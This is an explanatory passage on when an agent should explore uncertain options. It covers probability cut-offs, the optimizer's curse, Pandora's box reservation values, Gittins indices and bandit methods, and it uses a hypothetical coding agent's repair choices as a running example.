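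The same thing can happen when the chances belong to different agents. In one of Kosonen's examples, many defence systems could fire at an asteroid heading for Earth, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores that chance and doesn't fire, the asteroid will almost certainly strike, although together they would probably have stopped it. Small risks of harm add up in the same way. When someone fires a gun into the air above a crowd, the bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but quite likely to hit somebody.

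Defenders of cut-offs can reply that agents should judge the whole policy instead of the single act. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes this view of seatbelts, which do little on any one journey but reduce a substantial risk over a lifetime. The coding agent would then ask whether to check all hundred ideas, and the 63% chance of success is well above any cut-off. But somebody has to decide which acts belong to the same policy. Kosonen notes another problem in the asteroid case, where what one operator should do would depend on how many other systems exist, even distant ones the operator cannot affect.

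*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests ignoring a probability if it comes to less than 1 when multiplied by the number of such gambles a person will face. An agent with a hundred ideas at 1% each should consider them, because the product is exactly 1. With 99 such ideas the product is 0.99, so the agent should ignore them all, although the chance that at least one works is still 63%. The post calls the cut-off of 1 a little arbitrary and considers 0.001 for more cautious people. With that cut-off, an agent with a hundred ideas could ignore only chances below 1 in 100,000, so it would still consider ideas at 1%.

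The effect of a cut-off also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game with 10,000 balls numbered from −1 to 9,998. A player draws one ball at random and receives its number in dollars. The average prize is about $5,000 and the worst result is a loss of $1. But each result has a probability of only 1 in 10,000, so a player who ignores anything below 1 in 1,000 ignores every possible result. Kosonen discusses a version of the cut-off that avoids this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two extremes.

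Even that version has trouble with choices made in stages. Suppose a repair works only if an old backup still exists and the agent can read its format, each of which has a 1% chance. The whole plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so an agent with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 will ignore it. But if the agent happens to find the backup, the chance rises to 1% and it will go ahead with the repair. Kosonen shows that someone can exploit an agent whose evaluations shift like this by getting it to pay for something it could have kept for free.

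### The optimizer's curse

The arguments over cut-offs take the probabilities and payoffs as given, but an agent's estimates for unusual ideas are often little better than guesses. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low probabilities that can be calculated from those that mostly reflect ignorance. A lottery ticket's chance of winning is the first kind, and the agent's estimate for the forum post is the second. An agent has reason to be cautious about the second kind even without a cut-off.

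James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if its estimate of each option is unbiased. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the highest is more likely to be one that is too high. In their example, which the online entry *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

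The effect grows with the number of options. If the coding agent considers twenty paths that are no better than the lock, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-looking path will appear about 19 points better. With a hundred paths, it will appear about 25 points better. An agent that can produce ideas easily will therefore always have one that looks promising, whether or not any of them are good. The effect is weaker when some options really are much better than others, because errors then have less influence on which option looks best. Smith and Winkler confirmed this in a 2007 correction to their simulations.

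Their remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with the agent's prior for paths of that kind. Let *m* be the average true gain of similar paths, *τ* the standard deviation of their true gains, *σ* the standard deviation of the agent's error, and *x* its estimate. If the true gains and the errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

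The weight *w* is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences between paths. If all twenty paths are worthless, *w* is zero and so is the corrected gain. If the true gains instead average zero with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, *w* is 25/125, or 0.2. The path with the highest estimate of the twenty will then appear to be worth about 21 points on average. The correction reduces this to about 4.2, which is what that path is really worth on average.

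The agent needs a way to estimate *τ*. According to a 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the options themselves. For example, if the standard deviation is 10 for the agent's errors and 11.2 for its estimates, the extra variance (125 − 100) implies that the true gains have a standard deviation of about 5. Twenty estimates are too few to measure that spread well, so a record of how earlier ideas turned out would be a better guide.

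Estimates for long shots need the most correction because the agent usually knows least about them. The next table uses the same prior and an assumed typical error of a third of the agent's estimate.

| Estimated gain | Typical error (*σ*) | Weight on the estimate (*w*) | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.20 | 6.0 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.7 |

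As the promised gain grows, the corrected gain rises to a peak of 7.5 points and then falls, because the error grows with the promise and makes the estimate weaker evidence. Past that peak, adding zeros to the promise in the forum post gives the agent less reason to pursue it.

This result depends on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 makes a true gain of 300 points practically impossible. In a field where a few ideas are hundreds of times more valuable than the rest, the prior should allow for them, and the correction to a very high estimate would be smaller. The correction also doesn't affect Wilkinson's argument, because he assumes that the agent already has the right probabilities and asks how it should act on them.

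Shrinking an estimate weakens the case for committing to a path more than it weakens the case for testing the path first. With the 300-point claim, the agent has learned almost nothing from its own estimate, and the true gain could still easily be 5 points or −5. A perfect test would be worth about 1.6 points, so the agent should run it if it uses up 1 point, but not if it uses up 4.

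## With several uncertain paths, which comes first?

An agent that can investigate several options one at a time should usually start with the one with the highest reservation value. An option's reservation value is the guaranteed payoff that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payoff and paying to inspect the option. Ranking by reservation value often puts a long shot ahead of a safe option with a much higher average payoff.

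The economist Martin Weitzman proved this for what he called Pandora's problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Pandora has several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely each possible prize is. She opens boxes one at a time and can stop whenever she likes, keeping either the best prize she has found or a fallback she had from the start. A coding agent that tests several ways of fixing a crash is in much the same position. Ding and colleagues tested language models on a small version of the problem.

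### Reservation values and Pandora's rule

If *X* is the prize in a box and *c* is the cost of opening it, the reservation value *z* is the number that satisfies

*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)].

The right side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds a sure payoff of *z*, counting zero when it doesn't. On average, opening the box gains Pandora more than it costs if she already has a prize worth less than *z*, and less than it costs if her prize is worth more than *z*. For a box that holds a prize worth *R* with probability *p* and is otherwise empty, *z* is *R* − *c*/*p*, as long as the box is worth opening.

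Pandora's rule is to open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and to stop once her best prize is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed. Suppose she has no fallback and these two boxes:

| Box | Prize | Cost | Expected net payoff | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 100 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 4 | 6 | 100 − 4/0.1 = 60 |
| Safe | 50 for certain | 1 | 49 | 50 − 1 = 49 |

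She should open the long shot first. If it contains 100, she stops, and if it's empty, she opens the safe box for a net 49. Her expected payoff is −4 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 49 = 50.1. If she opens the safe box first, she has 50 and should still try the long shot, because a 10% chance of gaining another 50 is worth 5 and costs 4. Her expected payoff in that order is −1 − 4 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 50. She gets the same prize in either order, but starting with the long shot gives her a 10% chance of not having to pay for the safe box.

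The average prize doesn't determine the order, because prizes below *z* don't affect *z*. If the long shot yielded 40 instead of nothing when it failed, its average prize would rise from 10 to 46, but its reservation value would still be 60. Pandora opens a box early because its prize might end the search, and a mediocre prize won't do that. Weitzman concludes that long shots with large prizes are among the best boxes to open early, although the prize Pandora keeps is often more likely to come from another box.

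His example is a company that can research two technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha costs 15 and will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, researching only alpha is worth 55.5 and researching only omega is worth 19.7. The best plan still starts with omega and is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha.

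When several paths would be equally valuable if they worked, the agent should first try the one with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. A path with a 10% chance of working that takes two minutes to check should therefore come before one with a 30% chance that takes ten minutes.

### The coding agent with two alternatives

The coding agent's fallback is the lock, worth 60. The rewrite costs 4 to try and is worth 100 if it works. If it works with probability *p*, its reservation value is 100 − 4/*p*. This exceeds 60 exactly when *p* is above 10%, the same value as the lower threshold for a single trial.

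Suppose the agent could also put simultaneous saves in a queue. The queue would be worth 80 points, has a 60% chance of working, and takes 2 points to test, so its reservation value is 80 − 2/0.6, or about 77. If the rewrite has a 30% chance of working, its reservation value is about 87. The agent should therefore test the rewrite first, use it if it works, and otherwise test the queue. This plan is worth 75 points on average. Starting with the queue would lower the average by only 0.6 points, to 74.4, while installing the lock without testing either alternative would lower it by 15.

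An agent that looked only one test ahead would start with the queue, because testing it improves on the lock by an average of 10 points after costs (0.6 × 20 − 2), compared with 8 for the rewrite (0.3 × 40 − 4). Scully and Terenin (2025) give a similar example in *The Gittins Index* and note that looking only one step ahead can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan. The Gittins index is a more general ranking method that includes reservation values as a special case.

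### Why the rule is optimal

Weitzman proved the rule by showing that opening the box with the highest reservation value first improves any plan that starts with a different box. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) includes a later proof by Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, which is easier to follow because it can be pictured as a deal with an investor.

The investor pays to open each box and, if Pandora keeps a prize worth more than the box's reservation value *z*, gets the excess. By the definition of *z*, the average excess equals the cost of opening the box. The investor therefore breaks even if Pandora always keeps such prizes and loses money if she sometimes passes them up, so Pandora does at least as well with the investor as without. With the investor, opening boxes is free and each prize is capped at its box's *z*, so she can't do better than getting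 the highest capped prize every time.

Pandora's rule achieves this. The agent opens boxes in order of their caps, highest first, and stops when no remaining cap exceeds the best prize so far. It always takes a prize that is above its box's cap. In the example with two boxes, the long shot's capped prize is 60 with probability 10% and otherwise zero, and the safe box's is always 49. The higher of the two capped prizes is on average 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 49, which is again 50.1.

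The proof requires that Pandora open a box before taking its prize, that the prizes be independent, and that she can always return to an earlier box. Software and research agents usually don't meet the first two conditions, but they can often meet the third by saving their earlier work.

### Taking an option without inspecting it

The coding agent can start the rewrite without a trial, but Pandora can't take a closed box. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, removed this restriction and found that each box then needs a second number, its backup value *b*, which satisfies

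*c* = E[max(*b* − *X*, 0)].

When only one box is left, Pandora should take it unopened if her best alternative is worth less than the box's backup value, *b*, and ignore it if the alternative is worth more than *z*. In between, she should open it. At a 30% chance of success, the rewrite's *b* is 20 + 4/0.7, or about 26, and its *z* is about 87. The lock is worth 60, which is between the two, so the agent should run the trial. At a 90% chance, *b* reaches 60, so 90% is the upper threshold for a single trial.

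When there are several boxes, the option to take one without inspecting it can change which to inspect first. Doval imagines a student who can visit schools before choosing one, at a cost of 0.25 per visit. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. A has the higher reservation value (4, against 2.5 for B), so the student should visit A first if a visit is required before enrolling. But if the student can enrol without a visit, they should visit B first, because if B turns out to be worth 0, they can accept A unseen and save the cost of a second visit.

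Adding a third school can make every fixed order suboptimal. School C has a small chance of being worth 10, and the student should visit it first. If C turns out to be worth 1.5, the student should visit A next, but if C is worth 0, the student should visit B next.

Fu and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard when inspection is optional, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* and their paper independently found methods that get as close to the best payoff as the user wants, though more precision takes more computation. (*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) also shows that the problem is no harder than the other problems in the class called NP.)

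A much simpler approach guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff. The agent compares the value of following Pandora's rule with the value of taking the option with the highest average payoff without inspecting it, and does whichever is better. This works because the best plan's payoff is the sum of what it earns when it ends with an inspected option, minus all inspection costs, and what it earns when it ends with an uninspected one. Pandora's rule earns at least as much as the first part, and the highest average payoff is at least as large as the second.

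In *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, Scully and Doval (2024) consider a buyer who wants to minimise the total of the price paid and the cost of inspections. For each item, their method flips a weighted coin to decide whether the buyer must inspect it before buying or may only buy it unseen. The expected total is at most a third higher than the minimum.

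An agent with a good fallback can often avoid these complications. Doval proves that Pandora's rule remains optimal when the fallback is worth at least as much as every uninspected option's backup value. If a failed queue would leave the developer with 50 points, the queue's backup value is 55. This and the rewrite's backup value of 26 are below the lock's 60, so the coding agent can use Pandora's rule even though it could skip the tests.

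*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses both numbers to choose which AI model should answer a question. The system has a rough estimate of how well each model will do, and can get a better estimate, at a cost, before choosing. The paper adds the cost of these better estimates to the regret, which is the reward lost by not choosing the best model. In a test with general and biomedical questions, the total was 0.118, compared with 0.150 for a system that used only the rough estimates and 0.141 for one that always got all the better ones.

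They also tried using the same number of estimates on the models that looked closest to the best. This scored 0.128 on these questions and tied with their method on maths problems, where there were only two models to choose from. So some of the benefit comes from knowing how much to inspect rather than from the order of inspection.

### Options that reveal something about each other

Independence is probably the assumption that software agents break most often, because their ideas tend to rely on the same code, libraries and data. Suppose the coding agent has five designs that all need the undocumented database feature. For 1 point, it can read the database's source code to find out whether the feature exists. Reading the code doesn't fix the crash, so if the agent treats it as a box, the prize is zero and the reservation value is −1. An agent following Pandora's rule would never open this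 box, although doing so could settle the question for all five designs with a quarter of the points that one trial takes.

Weitzman expected that, other things being equal, it would be better to open a box whose prize is closely related to those in other boxes, but he saw no simple rule for how much better. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) explains why the general problem is so hard. The contents of the first few boxes could encode the location of the best one. Someone who knew the code would find the best box almost immediately, but nobody could learn the code from a reasonable number of past examples.

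Chawla and colleagues therefore compared their method with the best plan that fixes its search order in advance and decides only when to stop. For a searcher who wants to minimise the price paid plus the cost of searching, their method's total is at most 9.22 times that plan's. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) reduced the factor to 4.43 by recalculating reservation values after each box. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (Bansal, Huang and Zhu, 2025) reduced it to 4, the lowest that any fast method can guarantee under standard assumptions. For an agent that maximises its payoff minus costs, as the coding agent does, Chawla and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result.

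These are worst cases, and some kinds of dependence are easier to handle. *Markovian Pandora's box* (2025) solves one structured kind exactly, and *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation values remain optimal for many ways of learning during the search. In Bayesian optimisation, where a program looks for the best settings for an expensive process, Scully and Terenin report that recalculating these values after each trial matched or beat most other methods on standard tests. They point out that this approach uses what earlier results revealed about the remaining options but ignores what the next result might reveal. This is why an agent that recalculated after every trial would still never read the source code.

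### Deadlines, budgets and parallel tests

A coding agent can save each attempt as a separate copy of the code and return to it later, but a research agent may find that a price has changed or a volunteer is no longer available. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Pandora's rule can do extremely badly when options expire. In one example, two boxes each have a 1% chance of containing 100. Otherwise, the first contains 1 and the second contains nothing. Both cost about 0.99 to open, but the second is slightly cheaper, so it has a slightly higher reservation value. If Pandora opens it first, the first box expires and her average net payoff is about 0.01, compared with about 1 if she had opened the first box.

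Their solution is to choose a set of boxes that she can open before their deadlines, then take the first prize above a fixed threshold. The right set and threshold guarantee at least half of the best possible average payoff.

A limit on the number of tests can also reverse the order. If Pandora could open only one of the two boxes in the first example, she should choose the safe one, for a net 49 instead of 6. Likewise, a language-model agent with only one test left should look just one step ahead, which for the coding agent means testing the queue.

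Agents can also run several tests at once. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a fixed charge for each batch. In its example, the charge is 10 and each batch can hold two boxes. One box has a 10% chance of containing 100, another always contains 9, and each costs 1 to open. Neither is worth opening alone, but together they yield 18.1 on average for a total cost of 12. A third box always contains 100 but costs 91, so it is never worth opening. Its reservation value lies between the other two, so a method that only batches boxes with adjacent reservation values would miss the only profitable pair.

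In a footnote, Weitzman adapts the formula to cases where opening a box could cause an accident that ends the search and destroys every prize. If opening the long shot had a 5% chance of causing such an accident, its reservation value would fall from 60 to about 38. Pandora should then open the safe box first and stop there.

Pandora also knows the exact probabilities, while an agent has to estimate them. If the coding agent thinks the rewrite has a 30% chance of working but the true chance is 10%, the rewrite's reservation value should be 60 instead of 87, and the agent should test the queue first. The agent loses only 1 point on average from this mistake, because it can still test the queue if the rewrite fails.

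## Why does a long task change the threshold?

A long task lowers the threshold because the agent can reuse a discovery. Suppose the developer's list has ten storage problems instead of one, and on each problem a working rewrite would be worth 40 points more than a lock. The trial still uses 4 points in total, but a success now brings 400, so the lower threshold falls from 4/40, or 10%, to 4/400, or 1%. An agent that considered only the first problem would reject a rewrite with a 5% chance of working, but over all ten problems, investigating it is worth 0.05 × 400 − 4, or 16 points on average.

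The upper threshold stays at 90%. If the agent starts a rewrite that doesn't work, it finds out on the first problem and uses locks for the other nine, so it loses 40 points once, however long the list is. The agent can therefore also experiment without a trial, by attempting the rewrite on the first problem. With probability *p* it gains 40 points ten times, and otherwise it loses 40 points once, so the attempt is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, compared with 50% for a single problem.

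The lower threshold depends on the discovery remaining useful. If there is a 10% chance after each problem that a database update makes it worthless, the agent can expect to use it 6.5 times instead of ten, and the threshold is 1.5%. If each problem goes to a fresh copy of the agent that can't read the earlier notes, the original 10% threshold applies to every copy.

### Why exploration should come early

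As the agent works through the list, it has fewer chances left to use a discovery, and the thresholds rise again.

| Problems left | Chance needed to run the trial | Chance needed to attempt the rewrite if no trial is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 2% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 5% | 33% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

If the rewrite has a 3% chance of working, the agent should run the trial when at least four problems remain and skip it when there are three or fewer. If the trial is worth running, the agent should run it immediately, because waiting doesn't reduce the resources it uses, and the agent gives up a 3% chance of 40 points on every problem it solves first.

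*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler who plays a slot machine with several levers while waiting for friends. If the friends will probably arrive before the gambler could try every lever, the gambler should stay with the best of the first few. The same applies when the environment changes quickly, because the best option may change before the agent finds it.

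### Bandits and regret

The gambler faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. In the basic version, the agent learns about an option only by choosing it. Researchers have studied the problem since the Second World War, and some now use it to test language models.

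They usually measure performance by the total regret over all rounds. If option *j* pays Δⱼ less than the best option on average, and the agent chooses it *T*ⱼ times, then

regret = Σⱼ Δⱼ E[*T*ⱼ].

Russo and colleagues give an example with three options that either succeed or fail. An agent has tried option A 1,000 times with 600 successes, option B 1,000 times with 400 successes, and option C five times with two successes. An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated success rate will keep choosing A and never learn whether C is better. B has almost no chance of being the best, but C might be, so it deserves more attempts if many rounds remain.

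A simple remedy is to choose at random a fixed share of the time, but half of the exploratory choices would then go to B instead of C. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) points out that regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so an agent that still makes 10% of its choices at random after a million rounds keeps losing reward at a steady rate.

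Better methods explore less as they learn. In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved that, under mild assumptions, regret must eventually grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also found methods that achieve this rate. With logarithmic growth, going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the regret.

### The Gittins index

The Gittins index gives each option a single number, as reservation values do in Pandora's problem, and the agent picks the option with the highest one. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the index as the price per round that a rational agent would pay to use an option for as long as it liked. The formula, as *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) gives it, is

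index = max over τ of E[Σ γ^*t* *R*ₜ] / E[Σ γ^*t*],

where both sums run from round 0 to round τ − 1. *R*ₜ is the reward in round *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent chooses a stopping rule τ, which says when to give up on the option given the results so far.

The coding agent can use this even if it doesn't know how long its list is. Suppose that after each problem there is a 90% chance of another, so γ is 0.9 and the agent can expect ten problems. The rewrite has a 10% chance of working, and there is no trial. The best stopping rule is to use the rewrite once, then keep using it if it works and drop it if it fails. The expected total reward until stopping is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 20 = 118, and the expected number of rounds is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the index is 118/1.9, or about 62.

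A first attempt at the rewrite yields only 28 points on average, but its index is higher than the lock's 60, so the agent should attempt it. If γ were 0.5, meaning the agent expected two problems, the rewrite's index would be about 35 and the agent should use the lock. Uncertainty can raise an option's index because the agent can try the option and abandon it if it turns out to be bad. When rewards are normally distributed, more uncertainty about an option never lowers its index, according to *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*.

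John Gittins proved that this rule maximises expected discounted reward when the options are independent and the discount factor is constant. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on regret, but it doesn't hold when the agent knows exactly how many rounds remain. Lattimore studied a version of the index for that case, which depends on each option's estimated average, the uncertainty in that estimate and the number of rounds left. This version isn't always optimal, but its regret grows only logarithmically when rewards are normally distributed. Near the end, the index approaches the option's average so far, so the agent stops exploring.

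### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

The Gittins index can be hard to compute, so programmers often use simpler rules. An upper confidence bound is the highest average reward that an option could plausibly have, given the evidence. Auer and colleagues' version, UCB1, is for rewards between 0 and 1. After *n* rounds, it picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ⱼ),

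where *n*ⱼ is the number of times the agent has chosen option *j*. In the example with three options, the scores are 0.72 for A, 0.52 for B and 2.14 for C. The agent therefore tries C, and if C keeps succeeding 40% of the time, it will choose C about 140 more times before it goes back to A.

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's expected regret after *n* rounds is at most

8 Σ (ln *n* / Δⱼ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δⱼ,

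where both sums cover the options that are worse than the best one. The first term is larger when the gaps are small, because the agent needs more attempts to tell similar options apart.

William Thompson proposed another rule in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments in medical trials. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible success rate for each option from its current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest draw. Its chance of picking an option therefore equals the probability, under those beliefs, that the option is the best. In the example, it picks A 82% of the time, C 18% of the time and B almost never. It picks C less often if C keeps failing.

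For options that either succeed or fail, Thompson sampling's regret grows at the slowest possible rate in the long run. Russo and colleagues compared it with a rule that never explores, using options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. That rule sometimes got stuck on the worst option. If that option succeeded on its first two attempts, its estimated success rate stayed above the 50% the agent assumed for the others, so the agent never tried them.

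### Information-directed sampling

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling never try an option that cannot be the best, even if trying it would reveal which one is. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which one of *K* options pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. An extra option never pays more than one half, but the exact amount identifies the winner. Both methods skip the extra option and test the others one at a time, so their regret grows in proportion to *K*.

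The coding agent's trial is an option of this kind. If the rewrite works, the agent would have done 4 points better by starting it at once, and if it doesn't, by installing the lock. The trial is never the best choice in hindsight, so Thompson sampling never runs it, however long the list is. If the rewrite has a 10% chance of working, it attempts the rewrite without a trial 10% of the time.

Russo and Van Roy's method, information-directed sampling, sets the probability of each choice so as to minimise

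(expected regret in this round)² / (expected information about which option is best).

In their example, it picks the extra option first, so its regret doesn't depend on *K*. In the coding example, it runs the trial on the first problem if the rewrite has a 5% chance of working. If the chance is 1%, it runs the trial with a probability of 11% on each problem until it finds out whether the rewrite works.

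Information-directed sampling can also combine clues that are useless alone. Suppose one of 64 components is valuable and the agent can test them in groups. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining components each time and finds the valuable one in six steps, while Thompson sampling tests them one at a time and may need 64.

For rewards that vary by at most 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that expected regret over *T* rounds is at most √(½*KHT*). Here *K* is the number of options, and *H* is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which option is best, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent is sure. The same limit applies to Thompson sampling. Average regret per round therefore falls towards zero as *T* grows, and the limit is lower if the agent starts with a good idea of which option is best.

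### Why regret bounds don't settle a single task

These guarantees are of very little use for a list of ten problems. Suppose the rewrite works, so the lock is 40 points worse on each problem. With payoffs from 20 to 100, UCB1's guarantee limits regret to about 3,100 points, but an agent that chose the lock every time would lose only 400. The guaranteed limit stays above the loss from always choosing the lock until the list has about 170 problems.

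The bound for Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling is tighter but still too loose. With two options and a 10% chance that the rewrite works, it is 144 points of regret over ten problems, while an agent that never explored would lose 40 on average. The bound is lower than the regret from never exploring only beyond about 130 problems.

A guarantee also doesn't show which method will do better in practice. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that recommends 100 out of 1,000 items to each of 20,000 visitors. Total regret was 1,223 for UCB1, 135 for a rule that never explored, and 72 for Thompson sampling. When they tuned UCB1 to explore much less, its regret fell to 115.

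Most of these methods assume a long horizon. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that neither Thompson sampling nor upper confidence bounds come from calculating the best plan for the remaining rounds. On the last problem, information-directed sampling would still run a trial with a 5% chance of success, although the threshold is then 10%. Lattimore points out that UCB1's score for a neglected option even rises as the end approaches.

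Bandit methods are so useful online because trials can be repeated at low cost. Russo and colleagues contrast a website, which can show a new advertisement to a small group of visitors, with a company that changes its highway billboard every few months. A coding agent with one expensive trial and a handful of problems is more like the company, so it should calculate the threshold directly.

The knowledge gradient, another method that Russo and Van Roy discuss, does account for the number of rounds left. It scores each option by its expected payoff now plus the number of later rounds times the expected improvement in the next decision. For the coding agent, this gives exactly the 1% threshold with ten problems and the 10% threshold with one.

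The knowledge gradient's weakness is that it assigns no value to an observation that can't change the next decision. Suppose a familiar option succeeds half the time, and a new one has a 20% chance of succeeding three times in four and an 80% chance of succeeding once in four. One success raises the chance that the new option is the better one to 43%, which isn't enough to justify switching. A second success would raise it to 69%, which would be enough, but an agent using the knowledge gradient never makes the first attempt, however many rounds remain.

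### Paths that need several steps

On many paths, the agent has to finish several steps before it learns whether any of them were worthwhile. Suppose the rewrite will succeed only if an undocumented feature works, the feature can handle heavy traffic, and the agent can convert the old data. The agent can check these in turn for 4 points each, and each check has a 50% chance of success. The chance that all three succeed is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

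If the agent had to commit to all three checks in advance, it would spend 12 points, so the gain over the lock would have to exceed 12/0.125, or 96 points. If it can quit after a failure, it always runs the first check, but runs the second only half the time and the third only a quarter of the time. It then spends 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points on average, so the gain only has to exceed 7/0.125, or 56 points.

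The rewrite gains 40 points per storage problem. With one problem, that is too little to justify the rewrite, whether the agent can quit or must commit the effort in advance. With two problems the gain is 80 points, which is enough if the agent can quit. An agent that must commit the effort in advance would need three.

Quitting is less useful if the agent then has to undo its work. If undoing it takes another 4 points whenever a check fails, the expected cost rises to 10.5 points and the required gain to 84.

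The order of the checks matters too. If the checks have a 25%, 62.5% and 80% chance of success, the whole path still has a 12.5% chance. The agent needs a gain of 45 points if it starts with the check most likely to fail, but about 74 if it leaves that check until last. If the agent can choose the order and the checks use the same resources, it should start with the one most likely to rule the path out.

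An agent should also recalculate after each success, counting only the costs still ahead. In the original example, the required gain falls from 56 to 24 after one successful check, and to 8 after two. If the gain is 60 points, the path is worth 0.5 points at the start, 9 after the first success and 26 after the second. An agent that looked only one step ahead would never begin, because after one success the rewrite would still have only a 25% chance of working and the agent would still prefer the lock.

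In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers call the ability to plan for such later discoveries deep exploration. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) illustrate it in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* with a diver who starts at the top left of a square grid. At each step the diver sinks one row and moves left or right. Each move right carries a tiny penalty, and the penalties total 0.01 if the diver goes right for the whole dive. Only that route reaches a chest at the bottom right, which is equally likely to contain treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. The diver has two controls and doesn't know in advance which one means "right" in each square.

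| Method | Dives needed to learn the best route on a 50 × 50 grid |
|---|---|
| Go right whenever the way is known, otherwise guess | about 25 on average |
| Assume there is treasure until proved wrong | at most 50 |
| Guess before each dive whether there is treasure, and act on the guess | at most about 100 on average |
| Move at random | about 1.1 quadrillion on average |
| Explore only when the next step is informative | probably never |

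The last method fails because once the diver knows what the controls do in the first square, going right there again incurs a penalty and teaches the diver nothing immediately. Random moves fail because one wrong turn ruins a dive. Thompson sampling works if the diver keeps one guess for a whole dive, but drawing a new guess at every step is close to moving at random. So making an agent's individual steps more random is a poor way to get it through a long path.

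Even here, exploration is worthwhile only if the diver can use the discovery. A diver who already knows the controls but has only one dive would lose 0.01 on average by going to the chest, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out. With a second dive, the diver can choose to return only if the chest held treasure, and the two dives together are worth 0.485 on average.

### When other agents can use the discovery

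Other agents can also reuse a discovery. If ten agents in one company each have one storage problem and share their notes, the company's threshold for the trial is again 1%. An agent that counts only its own problem will not run the trial if the chance of success is below 10%, and above 10% it would prefer another agent to run it.

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyses bandit problems in which several agents learn from each other's results. Information is then a public good, so each agent is tempted to let the others produce it. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) solves a simpler version exactly. Each agent divides its time between a safe option and a risky one that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A good risky option pays out at random times and a bad one never does, so the first payout proves that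 the option is good. Until then, everyone grows more pessimistic about it. The paper's examples include health authorities testing the same new drug and oil companies exploring the same site.

If *N* agents cooperate, they should stop trying the risky option when the chance that it is good falls to

*μs* / ((*μ* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*),

where *s* is the safe option's payoff, *g* is a good risky option's average payoff, and *μ* is the agents' discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option pays out. Let *s* be 60, *g* be 100 and *μ* be 0.1, as when a good option would pay out ten times on average before the work ended. An agent that ignored the future would stop at 60%. One that took it into account but worked alone would stop at 12%, and ten cooperating agents would stop at 1.5%.

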